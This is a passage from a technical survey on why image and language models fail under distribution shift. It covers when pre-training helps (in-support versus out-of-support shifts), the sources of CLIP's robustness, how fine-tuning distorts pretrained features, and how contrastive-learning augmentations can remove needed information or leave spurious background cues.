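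In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) controlled how strongly image compression was linked to class by giving each ImageNet class its own compression setting with varying probability. As the link grew stronger, networks relied more on compression traces that people can hardly see, and strong links lowered accuracy on the original images. These networks learned from labels, so the traces helped only because they were correlated with the class. In masked prediction, a trace that runs through the whole image could help even without that correlation, though a pixel-based loss may give such faint traces little weight.

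### Recovering a cause and intervening on it

Even a perfect estimate of the right hidden variable does not show what would happen if someone changed it. In the cow and camel example, the effect of putting every animal on sand depended on whether the animal determined the landscape or the reverse. Both causal models can produce the same pictures, and a network trained to fill in missing parts would learn the same thing from either. Liu and colleagues' theorem has the same limit, because it concerns the probabilities of the concepts and allows any causal graph among them.

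Masking an object in a video hides it from the network, whereas an intervention would remove it from the scene. If a ball bounces off another ball that is masked, the video still shows the bounce, but without the other ball, the first would have rolled on. *Causal-JEPA* (2026) masks whole objects in videos and calls this a "counterfactual-like query". Its method greatly improved answers to counterfactual questions, although the paper did not check the learned influences against known causal graphs.

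*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out that a concept can be readable from a language model without affecting its predictions. Researchers test this by removing the concept's direction from the representation and measuring the change in performance. This intervention shows whether the model uses the concept, but not what the concept causes in the world. Learning what it causes requires data in which something acts on the hidden variables. Klindt and colleagues note that their theorem covers only the state of the world, and that a model must still learn the effects of actions.

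## Which distribution shifts pre-training helps with

Schölkopf and colleagues expected pre-training on a diverse collection to help under new conditions. But people usually then fine-tune the network on a much narrower set of labelled pictures, in which nearly all the cows may stand in pastures. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) offers the rule of thumb that pre-training can help with kinds of input missing from the fine-tuning data, but does not correct a bias in those data.

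### In-support and out-of-support shifts

A shift is *in-support* if all the new inputs could reasonably have occurred in the training data, which here means the fine-tuning data. Suppose 80% of cows in one country stand on grass and the rest on sand, while in another country only 20% stand on grass. Moving from the first country to the second is an in-support shift because the first country's pictures already include cows on sand. A shift is *out-of-support* if some of the new inputs could not have occurred in the training data, for example if all the training photographs were taken during the day and some of the new ones were taken at night.

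The distinction between in-support and out-of-support shifts is clearest for artificial data. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) trains networks on random functions whose coefficients lie between −1 and 1. Testing on coefficients between 0.5 and 1 is then an in-support shift, and testing on coefficients between 1 and 2 is an out-of-support shift. With photographs, someone has to decide how different an image must be from the training images to count as out-of-support.

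### The theorem in two dimensions

Cohen-Wang and colleagues start from logistic regression, a linear model that turns the score w·x into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)). Suppose it has to tell cows from camels using two numbers:

- x₁ is 1 for a green landscape, −1 for a sandy one, and 0 if it is too dark to see.
- x₂ describes how the animal's eyes reflect a flash. It is 1 for cows and −1 for camels at night, and 0 by day.

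All the fine-tuning pictures date from daytime, half of them show cows, and the landscape agrees with the animal in 90% of them. Let y be 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. Each training step, with step size η, changes the weights by

η × sum over examples of y x / (1 + e^(y w·x))

Every example has x₂ = 0, so w₂ never changes. Training moves w₁ until the predicted probability matches the 90% frequency, which happens at w₁ = ln 9, or about 2.2, wherever it started. Suppose pre-training has set w₂ to 3, while a model trained from scratch starts at 0. After fine-tuning, the two models give these probabilities for "cow":

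| Picture | From scratch | Pre-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass by day | 90% | 90% |
| Cow on sand by day | 10% | 10% |
| Cow at night | 50% | 95% |

Pre-training helps at night but makes no difference to the cow on sand.

The general theorem concerns fine-tuning inputs that all lie in a subspace W. If the loss has a minimum and the step size is suitable, training converges to

ŵ = w* + (the part of the initial weights at right angles to W)

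where w* depends only on the fine-tuning data. Pre-training can therefore affect the predictions only for inputs that lie at least partly outside W.

Oddly, this means that pre-training can protect against a perfect spurious correlation but not an imperfect one, because only a perfect correlation leaves the counterexamples out-of-support. Suppose x₁ is the landscape and x₂ is now the animal's shape, and the two always agree in the fine-tuning data. Because of labelling errors, both disagree with the label 5% of the time. The data then determine only the sum of the weights, which converges to ln 19 (about 2.9), while the difference between them keeps its initial value. If pre-training has put a weight of 4 on shape and 0 on landscape, fine-tuning ends with about 3.5 and −0.5, and the model recognizes a cow on sand. A model that starts from zero ends with about 1.5 on each and gives both classes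 equal probability. Adding a few cows on sand to the data would determine both weights and remove the influence of pre-training.

The proof relies on the linear model having only one best solution within W. A deep network can usually fit its training data in many ways, and its starting point may influence which one it finds, even for familiar inputs. The theorem therefore suggests what to expect from real networks but doesn't prove it.

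### Measuring the benefit

Comparing accuracy on shifted data is not enough to test the prediction, because models with higher ordinary accuracy tend to do better under a shift too. *Effective robustness*, a measure that *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduced, corrects for this. It is the amount by which a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what the trend among models trained from scratch predicts from its ordinary accuracy. Cohen-Wang and colleagues calculate it as

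A_shift − Φ(a × Φ⁻¹(A_ordinary) + b)

Here A_shift and A_ordinary are the model's accuracies on shifted and ordinary data, Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and a and b come from a straight line fitted to the models trained from scratch. If the trend predicts 63% accuracy on shifted data for a model that reaches 69%, the model's effective robustness is 6 percentage points.

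They fitted the trend to 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet and compared it with 55 pre-trained models fine-tuned on ImageNet. The largest pre-trained model had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion captioned images. On ImageNet-V2, a later attempt to collect photographs in the same way as the original test set, no pre-trained model had an effective robustness above 1.80 points. On ImageNet Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings, some had substantial effective robustness.

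To control the type of shift, Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet in four ways:

| Shift | Fine-tuning images | Test images | Type | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half have a tint specific to their class, the rest a random tint | Random tints | In-support | Close to zero |
| Label | Half the classes are four times as common as the others | Frequencies reversed | In-support | Close to zero |
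| Unseen tint | No added tint | Random tints | Out-of-support | Substantial |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support | Substantial |

Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two pre-trained networks in up to three ways each, and took the trend from a single network at different stages of its training from scratch. Changing the share of images with a class-specific tint made little difference until the share reached 90%, when the pre-trained networks showed some effective robustness. They suggest that randomly tinted images were so rare at that share that the shift was nearly out-of-support. This fits the theorem's prediction about perfect links.

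The rule also depends on thorough fine-tuning. Fine-tuning briefly or with a low learning rate preserved some effective robustness even on the spurious tint shift, but it lowered accuracy on both ordinary and shifted images.

Natural shifts usually mix the two types. Cohen-Wang and colleagues separated them by training a classifier to tell ImageNet pictures from those in a shifted collection. They called a picture out-of-support if, by the classifier's estimate, it was less than a fifth as likely under ImageNet as under the shifted collection. Even after they matched the two groups for difficulty, effective robustness was much higher on the out-of-support pictures, both for sketches and for the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R. The in-support groups were small, though, with 162 of 50,889 sketches and 588 of 30,000 renditions.

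ImageNet-V2 fits the rule less well. The method classed 8,080 of its 10,000 pictures as out-of-support, but pre-training gave very little effective robustness on either group. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that these pictures are harder than the originals but not different in kind. That is plausible, since the two groups are difficult to tell apart by eye. But this explanation makes the rule hard to refute, because one can always blame another problem when pre-training fails to help with an out-of-support shift.

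### A biased dataset and 64 edited photographs

In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. A classifier that learns hair colour from them can use gender as a clue, which makes it do badly on blond men. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore measured accuracy on the combination of gender and hair colour, out of the four, where it was lowest. Fine-tuning CLIP on the full collection gave very little effective robustness.

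They then took 32 photographs of women and used an image generator to change only the hair, from blond to brown or black, or the reverse. Fine-tuning CLIP on the 64 original and edited pictures gave high accuracy and high effective robustness, although none of them showed a man. Networks trained from scratch on edited pictures were also robust, but they were less accurate even with many more examples. Pre-trained networks were also better at applying what they had learned from women to men. Balancing the numbers of blond and non-blond women without editing the photographs also worked, but less well.

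The edited photographs, like the revised film reviews of Kaushik and colleagues, break the link between the label and everything that normally goes with it. Pre-training had not broken this link, even though CLIP had presumably seen many blond men.

Satellite photographs gave a similar result. The test photographs were newer than the training photographs, and each model was scored on the region where it did worst. Pre-training helped, and so did retraining the final layer on data balanced across regions. The two methods mostly corrected different mistakes, and combining them gave the highest effective robustness.

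*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) also tested the effect of pre-training on CelebA performance, comparing an ordinary classifier pre-trained on 1.2 million labelled ImageNet pictures with a generative classifier trained from scratch. A generative classifier learns what the images in each class look like and picks the class that makes a new image most probable. Pre-training improved the ordinary classifier but did not significantly close the gap in effective robustness between the two. Because it did help a little, the claim that pre-training does not correct bias is best read as a rule with exceptions.

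These results narrow the causal claim. Pre-training on a diverse collection can teach a network separate features for hair and gender, or for animals and landscapes. Fine-tuning then determines which features the network uses to predict the label, and its loss is averaged over the fine-tuning data alone. If a spurious feature predicts the label well in those data, using it can lower the loss, however many other environments the pre-training data covered.

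### Where CLIP's robustness came from

CLIP can classify pictures without fine-tuning, by choosing the class name whose representation best matches the picture. Used this way, it lost about 6 percentage points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, whereas most ImageNet models lost about 12. This seems to conflict with the maximum of 1.80 points that Cohen-Wang and colleagues found, but all their pre-trained models had been fine-tuned. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which effective robustness fell almost continuously during fine-tuning. Pre-training may therefore help on ImageNet-V2 until fine-tuning removes most of the benefit.

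Fang and colleagues tested five possible sources of CLIP's robustness:

- **Number of images.** Earlier studies had found that training on a random subset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.
- **Captions in training.** Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. Networks that learned from the text followed the same trend as networks that learned from class labels for the same pictures.
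- **Wording of the class names.** Some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, as mixing in random guesses would.
- **The contrastive loss.** Several contrastive methods pre-trained on ImageNet had little or no effective robustness.
- **The choice of images.** Networks trained on a varied collection of 15 million Flickr photographs had higher effective robustness than networks trained on ImageNet.

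Fang and colleagues also used the Flickr collection to test training with almost no language. They pre-trained a network on the photographs with SimCLR, then fine-tuned it on the 11% whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The network reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted data, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP, and its effective robustness was similar. They conclude that the choice of training images explains nearly all of CLIP's advantage.

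This supports the idea that broad data stand in for many environments, but it is evidence against a large contribution from contrastive learning. Training with cropping and recolouring on ImageNet alone did not produce robustness to natural shifts. The 2020 study that introduced effective robustness found that most of the highest-accuracy models above the trend had trained on much more data than ImageNet, but that some models trained on more data gained no effective robustness.

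Part of CLIP's advantage may come from the way researchers measure it. Sketches are new to a network trained on ImageNet, but training sets of web images already include many. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and Balashankar (2023) therefore corrected for accuracy on several ordinary test sets, which together covered the training data of all the models, and found that CLIP's advantage shrank.

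Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested this directly by removing sketches, paintings and other renditions from the training data. They trained CLIP on three sets of 57 million web images each, and removed misplaced images from the test sets:

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
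| 13 million renditions, the rest photographs | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training data contained none. Photographs helped a little, since networks trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

This changes how to interpret Cohen-Wang and colleagues' rule. Sketches are out-of-support relative to a fine-tuning set of ImageNet photographs, but not relative to pre-training data that includes millions of drawings from the web. Apparent extrapolation may often be memory of the pre-training data. This is consistent with the causal account, which requires training to sample enough of the relevant interventions. But that account gives no reason to expect that pre-training on varied landscapes would prepare a network for images of embroidery.

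Having seen similar pictures is not always enough. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, measured how well CLIP matched each test picture to its correct label before fine-tuning. This predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much better than the picture's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the pre-training data. They divided five benchmarks into well-matched and poorly matched pictures:

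| Method | Well matched | Poorly matched |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| Best single fine-tuning method | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training that includes the test environment | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit what the network learned in pre-training, but the table only partly supports this. The poorly matched pictures were harder even for networks trained in the test environment. The best method also improved on plain CLIP by more on these pictures (9.0 points) than on the well-matched ones (5.7 points), so fine-tuning did teach the network something new.

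The camera-trap images from Beery and colleagues remained difficult. The single method that did best on average was 63.5% accurate on well-matched pictures from new locations and 19.9% accurate on poorly matched ones. When training included those locations, accuracy was 93.4% and 83.2%, respectively.

*CLIMP* (2026) provides some evidence that robustness to distribution shift depends on more than the training data. Its networks use Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. On the ImageNet-O test set, they outperformed a CLIP model trained on a dataset 167 times larger. On ImageNet-R, however, a transformer trained for the comparison did better, so the advantage depends on the shift.

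### How fine-tuning can distort features

In the table from Teterwak and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning made CLIP worse at recognizing well-matched pictures in new environments. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains how this can happen. It compares full fine-tuning, which changes the whole network, with *linear probing*, which trains only a new final layer.

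Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂, and pre-training has found the feature b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1. The final layer multiplies this feature by a number v, which starts at 0. Every fine-tuning example has x₂ = 0. Linear probing raises v to 1, which makes the network's output correct for every input.

Full fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together until their product is 1. With very small steps, it stops at v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27. The fine-tuning data doesn't change b₂, so the network computes x₁ + 0.79x₂. This fits the fine-tuning data perfectly, but the output is 21% too low when only x₂ is present. In the logistic regression theorem, fine-tuning didn't change the weights for missing directions. Here the pre-trained feature for x₂ is also unchanged, but v was fitted to the changed feature for x₁ and is now wrong for x₂.

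Across ten benchmarks, full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy on ordinary test data and linear probing 83%. On shifted data, full fine-tuning averaged 59% and linear probing 66%. Full fine-tuning did better than linear probing on shifted data when the pre-trained features were poor or the shift was very small.

Kumar and colleagues propose linear probing followed by full fine-tuning. In the example, the network already fits the data after linear probing, so full fine-tuning changes nothing. On the benchmarks, the combination beat full fine-tuning alone by 1 point on ordinary data and 10 on shifted data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found no such benefit on their in-support shifts, as one would expect if the problem there is the fine-tuning data rather than damage to the features.

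### Self-supervised and supervised pre-training

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, found that self-supervision improved robustness to adversarial attacks, incorrect training labels and common image corruptions, and helped networks detect unfamiliar inputs. *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness* (2021) found that including a self-supervised task in training improved robustness to attacks that make small changes to the pixels, but could reduce robustness to larger changes.

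Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, compared supervised training with self-supervised methods and autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct their inputs. They found that the representations learned without labels generalized better under many artificial and realistic shifts. They attribute this to the training objective, which depends only on the input in these methods, while supervised training favors features that predict the label. If grass is enough to identify the cows in the training images, for example, a supervised network may not learn to represent the animal well.

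Fang and colleagues found less favourable results for contrastive pre-training on ImageNet, but they corrected for ordinary accuracy and studied natural shifts rather than artificial corruptions. ReLIC's results also depended on the shift, since it did better than supervised training when contrast was altered but not when zoom blur was added. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general ranking of the two kinds of pre-training.

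### Newer vision and language models

Larger pre-training datasets have not removed the problem of misleading context. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on photographs of everyday scenes, comparing pictures of each kind of object with its usual companions, such as a toaster with a microwave, and with unusual ones, such as a toaster with a car. Scores were between 5.4 and 11.0 points lower with unusual companions. The gap was 9.5 points for CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, and 11.0 for a version trained on about two billion. In one family of object detectors, a larger network reduced the gap from 9.5 to 5.4 points.

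Photographs with unusual companions could be harder for other reasons, so Gairola and colleagues also generated artificial scenes. They fine-tuned DINOv3, a recent self-supervised model, on the everyday photographs with different augmentations. The figures are F1 scores:

| Fine-tuning data | Usual companions | Unusual companions | Pairs never seen together in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 89.7% | 67.5% | 62.6% |
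| Pasted objects | 93.8% | 94.4% | 95.0% |
| Pasted objects, favouring unusual pairs | 94.6% | 95.5% | 96.1% |

Poor rendering does not explain the low scores. In an earlier version of the scenes, people identified the main object 98.3% of the time when it appeared alone and 97.3% of the time when it appeared with objects never seen with it in the fine-tuning data. The standard DINOv3 model's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 67.0%.

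Pasting objects into the fine-tuning pictures therefore achieved what pre-training had not, and choosing unusual pairs added little. The improvement was much smaller on real photographs, where the gap between usual and unusual companions fell from 5.5 points to 4.1 with pasting and to 3.9 with pasting in unusual pairs. The artificial scenes may exaggerate the benefit because some of the pasted objects were computer-generated too.

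The pairs never seen together are out-of-support for the fine-tuning data, so under the rule, pre-training could help with them. DINOv3's low score does not refute the rule, because Gairola and colleagues did not train the same network from scratch for comparison. But the score shows how much error can remain after pre-training on hundreds of millions of images. The unusual scenes hardly affected another pre-trained model, the object detector Grounding DINO, even though it was not fine-tuned.

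In another example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that pre-trained networks handled flipped pictures better than the trend predicted. *What DINO saw* (2026) took features from DINOv2, an earlier model in the same series, and trained a linear classifier to mark the objects in photographs. The overlap between the predicted and correct regions fell from 0.76 to 0.48 when the photographs were turned upside down. A pre-trained network can have high effective robustness and still do badly, because effective robustness compares it only with networks trained from scratch.

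Transformers also have trouble outside the range of their pre-training data. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) trained a small transformer to infer straight-line functions from examples, using inputs between 0 and 1. The model was accurate in that range but sharply less accurate for inputs between −1 and 0, although these were no larger in magnitude. A straight line follows the same rule in both ranges, so the model had apparently learned something narrower than that rule.

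For language models, Cohen-Wang and colleagues discuss earlier work in which pre-training reduced reliance on spurious correlations by helping the models generalize from the few training examples that broke the correlation. That fits their rule if such examples are rare enough to make the shift nearly out-of-support. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) suggests that some examples are still necessary. When 1% or less of the problems in reinforcement learning after pre-training came from a rarer context, the models made little progress. This evidence is indirect, because the experiment varied how often a context appeared, not whether it was spuriously linked to the answer.

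*Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) uses a causal model to identify when a classifier could handle a single input outside its training data. It separates the hidden factors that determine the label from those that change, much like content and style. Without further assumptions, the problem has no solution, because an unfamiliar input could belong to any class. The paper shows that the factors that determine the label can still be recovered if the change is moderate, or if it is sparse, even when severe. For example, a cow may still be recognizable in a photograph covered by thin mist or with a black patch over one corner, but not in one covered by thick fog.

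## How the assumed invariances fail

Training for invariance does damage when it teaches a network to ignore something a later task needs. It can also leave in a background or other easy clue that the network should ignore. Both mistakes are easy to make in contrastive learning because people choose the augmentations before they know the task.

### Augmentations that remove what a task needs

Recolouring teaches a network to treat a red flower and a yellow one as the same. This is harmless for telling flowers from cars, but probably not for telling one species of flower from another. Similarly, a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, and a mirror image of a normal chest X-ray has the heart on the right, as in the rare condition dextrocardia.

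Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured this kind of loss in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*. They trained models with MoCo, a contrastive method, on about 125,000 ImageNet photographs of 100 kinds of object, with or without random rotations in multiples of 90° among the augmentations. They then fitted linear classifiers to the frozen representations. Adding the rotations lowered accuracy at identifying a picture's orientation from 61.1% to 43.3% (chance is 25%), and accuracy at naming the object from 81.0% to 79.4%.

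Their remedy, leave-one-out contrastive learning, keeps track of each augmentation instead of discarding it. With rotation and recolouring, it works as follows:

1. Make two views of a photograph with independently chosen angles and colours.
2. Make another view with the first view's angle and new colours, and one with the first view's colours and a new angle.
3. Train one output of the network to match the two original views, whatever their angles and colours.
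4. Train another output to match the first view only with the view at the same angle, and to treat the photograph's other views as different pictures. Do the same for colour with a separate output.

The outputs share most of the network, so the shared layers have to retain both angle and colour. A later classifier can use or ignore them. With rotation, this method reached 65.2% on orientation and 80.2% on objects.

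The advantage seemed larger on photographs of 1,010 species from the iNaturalist collection. MoCo with its usual augmentations was 36.2% accurate. Leave-one-out training reached 45.9% when Xiao and colleagues added rotation and random textures and joined its outputs into one long representation. But most of that difference has other causes, as a comparison of four networks with the same augmentations shows:

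| Method | Objects | Species | Corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 77.9% | 39.5% | 47.4% |
| Leave-one-out | 78.5% | 41.7% | 45.4% |
| MoCo, several outputs joined | 80.8% | 43.4% | 48.3% |
| Leave-one-out, outputs joined | 82.2% | 45.9% | 48.0% |

The extra augmentations alone raised MoCo's accuracy in classifying species from 36.2% to 39.5%, and joining several outputs raised it to 43.4%. Keeping track of the augmentations accounts for the last 2.5 points.

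Xiao and colleagues also tested the outputs separately. A classifier that used only the output trained to ignore every augmentation identified species with 38.5% accuracy and corrupted photographs with 48.0%. Adding the texture-sensitive output raised accuracy on species to 43.0% but lowered it on corrupted photographs to 44.1%. Texture helps identify a bird, but noise and blur distort it, so neither keeping nor discarding it would have suited both tasks.

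### Harm to particular classes

Even within one task, an augmentation can help most classes and harm a few. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) trained networks on labelled ImageNet images and varied the minimum crop size from 100% to 8% of the image. Smaller crops raised average accuracy, but accuracy on the class "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%. The harm carried over to other tasks. They froze the networks and trained linear classifiers on top to identify 10,000 iNaturalist species. Random crops during pre-training lowered accuracy on one species from 70% to 30%.

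Their explanation is that the same crop can preserve the correct label for one class and change it for another. They prove that if an alteration changes the correct label but training keeps the old one, a network that fits the training data perfectly must be wrong about the altered picture. This explanation is incomplete, because weight decay, a penalty on large weights that alters no pictures, also harmed some classes. By their statistical test, 4.5% of classes did not benefit from random crops in a standard network, and 30.3% did not benefit from weight decay.

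Part of the apparent harm comes from ImageNet's labels, which allow only one name per picture. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) rescored networks trained with different crop strengths, using labels that accept every plausible name. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37, and with these labels "barn spider" did best with the strongest crops.

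Much of the remaining harm comes from overlap between classes. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car", so the network learns to call wheels cars. In the worst-affected classes, about 53% of the confusions were between similar things, such as a frying pan and a wok, and 21% were between things that appear together, such as an academic gown and a mortarboard. Another 16% were between near-synonyms, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and 10% were between unrelated things, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

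Balestriero and colleagues had tried the obvious remedy, which is to stop cropping the pictures of classes that lose accuracy. This made matters worse. In the example, it would leave the wheel pictures whole while the crops of cars still looked like wheels. Kirichenko and colleagues instead weakened the crops for the classes that the network had begun to name too often, such as "car":

| Random crops | All 1,000 classes | 50 worst-affected classes | Other 950 classes |
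|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.79% | 53.93% | 77.99% |
| Mild for every class | 74.65% | 59.11% | 75.47% |
| None for the harmed classes | 76.11% | 43.02% | 77.85% |
| Weaker for 50 over-named classes | 76.68% | 56.34% | 77.75% |

The last policy recovers nearly half of what the worst-affected classes had lost, but lowers overall accuracy by 0.1 points. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) tests a different remedy on five datasets and reports that it reduces how much augmentation widens the gap between the best and worst classes. Kirichenko and colleagues' method needs labels to find the classes the model predicts too often, so it doesn't help in contrastive pre-training.

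### What predicting the augmentation can teach

Leave-one-out training is a form of *equivariant* self-supervised learning. Strictly, a representation is equivariant if altering the image changes the representation in a corresponding way. Researchers often use the word more loosely, for any representation that reveals how the image was altered. A simple method, RotNet, rotates each image by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° and trains a network to predict the angle. It is not obvious why this should help to classify objects, since the angle is chosen at random, regardless of class.

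Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Equivariance in Self-supervised Learning*, give a causal answer. The class and the angle both affect the altered picture, and independent causes usually become dependent once we observe their common effect. If a car has crashed, for example, learning that it was raining makes a damaged road a less likely explanation. In the same way, knowing that a picture shows a cow makes it easier to work out which way up it is. With class C, augmentation A and representation Z, they prove that in almost all cases

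I(A; C | Z) = H(A | Z) − H(A | Z, C) > 0

Here H is the remaining uncertainty about the augmentation, so adding the class to the representation almost always improves the prediction.

Suppose the class C and the augmentation A are each 0 or 1, chosen by separate coin tosses, and the picture shows only their sum. A sum of 0 or 2 reveals the augmentation. A sum of 1, which comes up half the time, reveals it only if the class is also known, so knowing the class adds half a bit of information about the augmentation on average. If the augmentation has four possible values instead of two, the class adds three quarters of a bit. If the augmentation has two values but the picture shows A + 2C, every total identifies both variables and the class adds nothing. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that, in this model, weighting A and C equally is best, and that the guaranteed benefit of knowing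 the class grows with the number of possible augmentations.

The proof doesn't fully explain what a network learns. When the sum is 1, the network can't determine the class either, and no feature computed from a picture can contain more information about the angle than the picture does. Wang and colleagues therefore extend the theory to a measure of information that counts only what a limited model can use. Under this measure, extracting the class first may make the angle easier to predict. The result shows that class features would help, but not that training finds them.

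Another of their theorems is meant to guarantee that a representation revealing the augmentation also reveals the class. As printed, it contradicts their own counterexample, in which the augmentation is attached to the image, so a network can read it off without learning anything about the class. Reversing one sign makes the theorem true, but the class information it then guarantees is never above zero.

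The experiments give the idea some support. Wang and colleagues compared seven alterations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Learning to predict quarter-turns or vertical flips produced representations that could be used to classify objects with more than 60% accuracy, while the other five alterations improved little on the 34% achieved with an untrained network. The theory can explain some of these failures, since greyscale conversion is so easy to detect that knowing the class adds nothing, and a horizontal flip is hard to detect even when the class is known. In a separate test, training the network to represent the class slightly improved its predictions of rotation angles, and training it to remove class information made them worse.

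The network's design affected RotNet's accuracy much more than SimCLR's augmentations did, although Wang and colleagues credit the augmentations with bringing RotNet close to SimCLR. The augmentations raised RotNet's accuracy on a standard network only from 56.92% to 59.06%. With the same augmentations, RotNet reached 82.26% on a network whose architecture builds in quarter-turns, compared with 89.49% for SimCLR.

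### Nuisances that no augmentation changes

Cropping and recolouring a photo of a cow in a pasture doesn't remove the pasture, so the pasture counts as content even if the later task doesn't require it. Qiang and colleagues point out that a network can then match the views by background alone if every animal in a batch has a different background.

They write x for one view, x⁺ for the other and s for the hidden nuisance. A batch then follows the distribution

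p(x⁺, x, s) = p(x⁺ | x, s) × p(x) × p(s | x)

Their ideal batch has p(s) in place of p(s | x), as it would after an intervention that assigned scenery at random. Since they can't change the scenery, they choose which photographs to put together, using a technique that statisticians developed for estimating the effects of treatments without an experiment:

1. Fit a generative model that estimates s for every photograph.
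2. For each value of s, calculate how probable it makes each photograph in the collection. This list of probabilities is the photograph's score.
3. Pick a photograph at random and fill the batch with those whose scores are closest to its own.

For example, if a grassy background has a likelihood of 0.9 under two photographs and 0.2 under a third, its scores are 45%, 45% and 10%. When photographs have identical scores, their scenery doesn't help tell them apart. Qiang and colleagues prove that a batch with exactly matching scores behaves like a sample from the ideal distribution. Their worst-case guarantee also requires a wide range of environments. For every spurious link a network might use, there must be an environment in which relying on that link is worse than guessing.

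These are their results for SimCLR with ordinary and matched batches:

| Test | Ordinary batches | Matched batches |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.45% | 73.66% |
| Paintings, after training on other styles | 74.3% | 79.2% |
| Coloured digits, colours reversed | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Waterbirds, average | 76.2% | 78.0% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 19.2% | 24.9% |

The task in Waterbirds is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most training pictures show the bird against its usual background. The worst group is the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy. Even with matched batches, the classifier's accuracy on this group is below the 50% that guessing would give, presumably because it relies on the background.

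The improvement on ImageNet needs another explanation, because its test photographs come from the same distribution as the training ones. Matched batches contain similar pictures, which makes the matching task harder. The harder task might improve the representation whether or not the similarity involves a spurious feature. Qiang and colleagues ruled out one alternative, that SimCLR benefits from features in the generative model. Those features alone gave only 35.4% accuracy, and initializing SimCLR with them slightly lowered its accuracy.

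The method also depends on s being a nuisance variable, which unlabelled images can't confirm. If the generative model encoded the kind of animal in s, each batch would contain animals of the same kind, and the network would learn to tell them apart by their backgrounds.

Three other remedies for spurious correlations face a similar problem. Without labels, each needs an indirect sign of which correlations are spurious, and a useful feature could produce the same sign. In Qiang and colleagues' summary, *Views Can Be Deceiving* (Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) expands the feature space to create more varied training views. Park and colleagues (2024) start from the observation that spurious correlations push networks towards representations that use fewer dimensions, while Zhu and colleagues (2023) give less weight to examples that may contain such correlations.

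### Easy features that crowd out others

A network may also learn only some of the factors that its views share. Suppose a batch contains 256 photographs of animals, and each background has one of 65,536 equally likely patterns (equivalent to sixteen yes-or-no features) that survive every augmentation. The chance that a given photograph shares its background with any of the other 255 is about 0.4%. A network that represents only the background can therefore match nearly every pair of views, and also learning about the animals would hardly reduce its loss.

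*Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (2020) proves that contrastive training has many local minima that discard significant information, even when the representation has plenty of room for it. For example, when images combine a digit with a background object, contrastive methods learn the object and ignore the digit. On faces, they mainly capture ethnicity and partly ignore other attributes. Networks trained on rendered objects also lost shared content, although an ideal solution would recover all of it.

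Xiao and colleagues' rotation experiment is probably another case. In one version they always rotated both views by the same angle, which made the angle part of the content. Accuracy on orientation was still only 45.5%, barely above the 43.3% with independent rotations. The angle separates the pictures into at most four groups, so it probably added little to the other features the network could use for matching.

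One remedy is to remove the easy feature with a stronger augmentation. When Xiao and colleagues left recolouring out of one view, accuracy on objects fell from 81.0% to 74.9%. They attribute the drop to the matching task becoming too easy. But recolouring also removes information that a classifier of flowers or birds might need, so preventing this failure can cause the one described earlier. Matched batches avoid this conflict because they make the background useless for matching without altering any picture.

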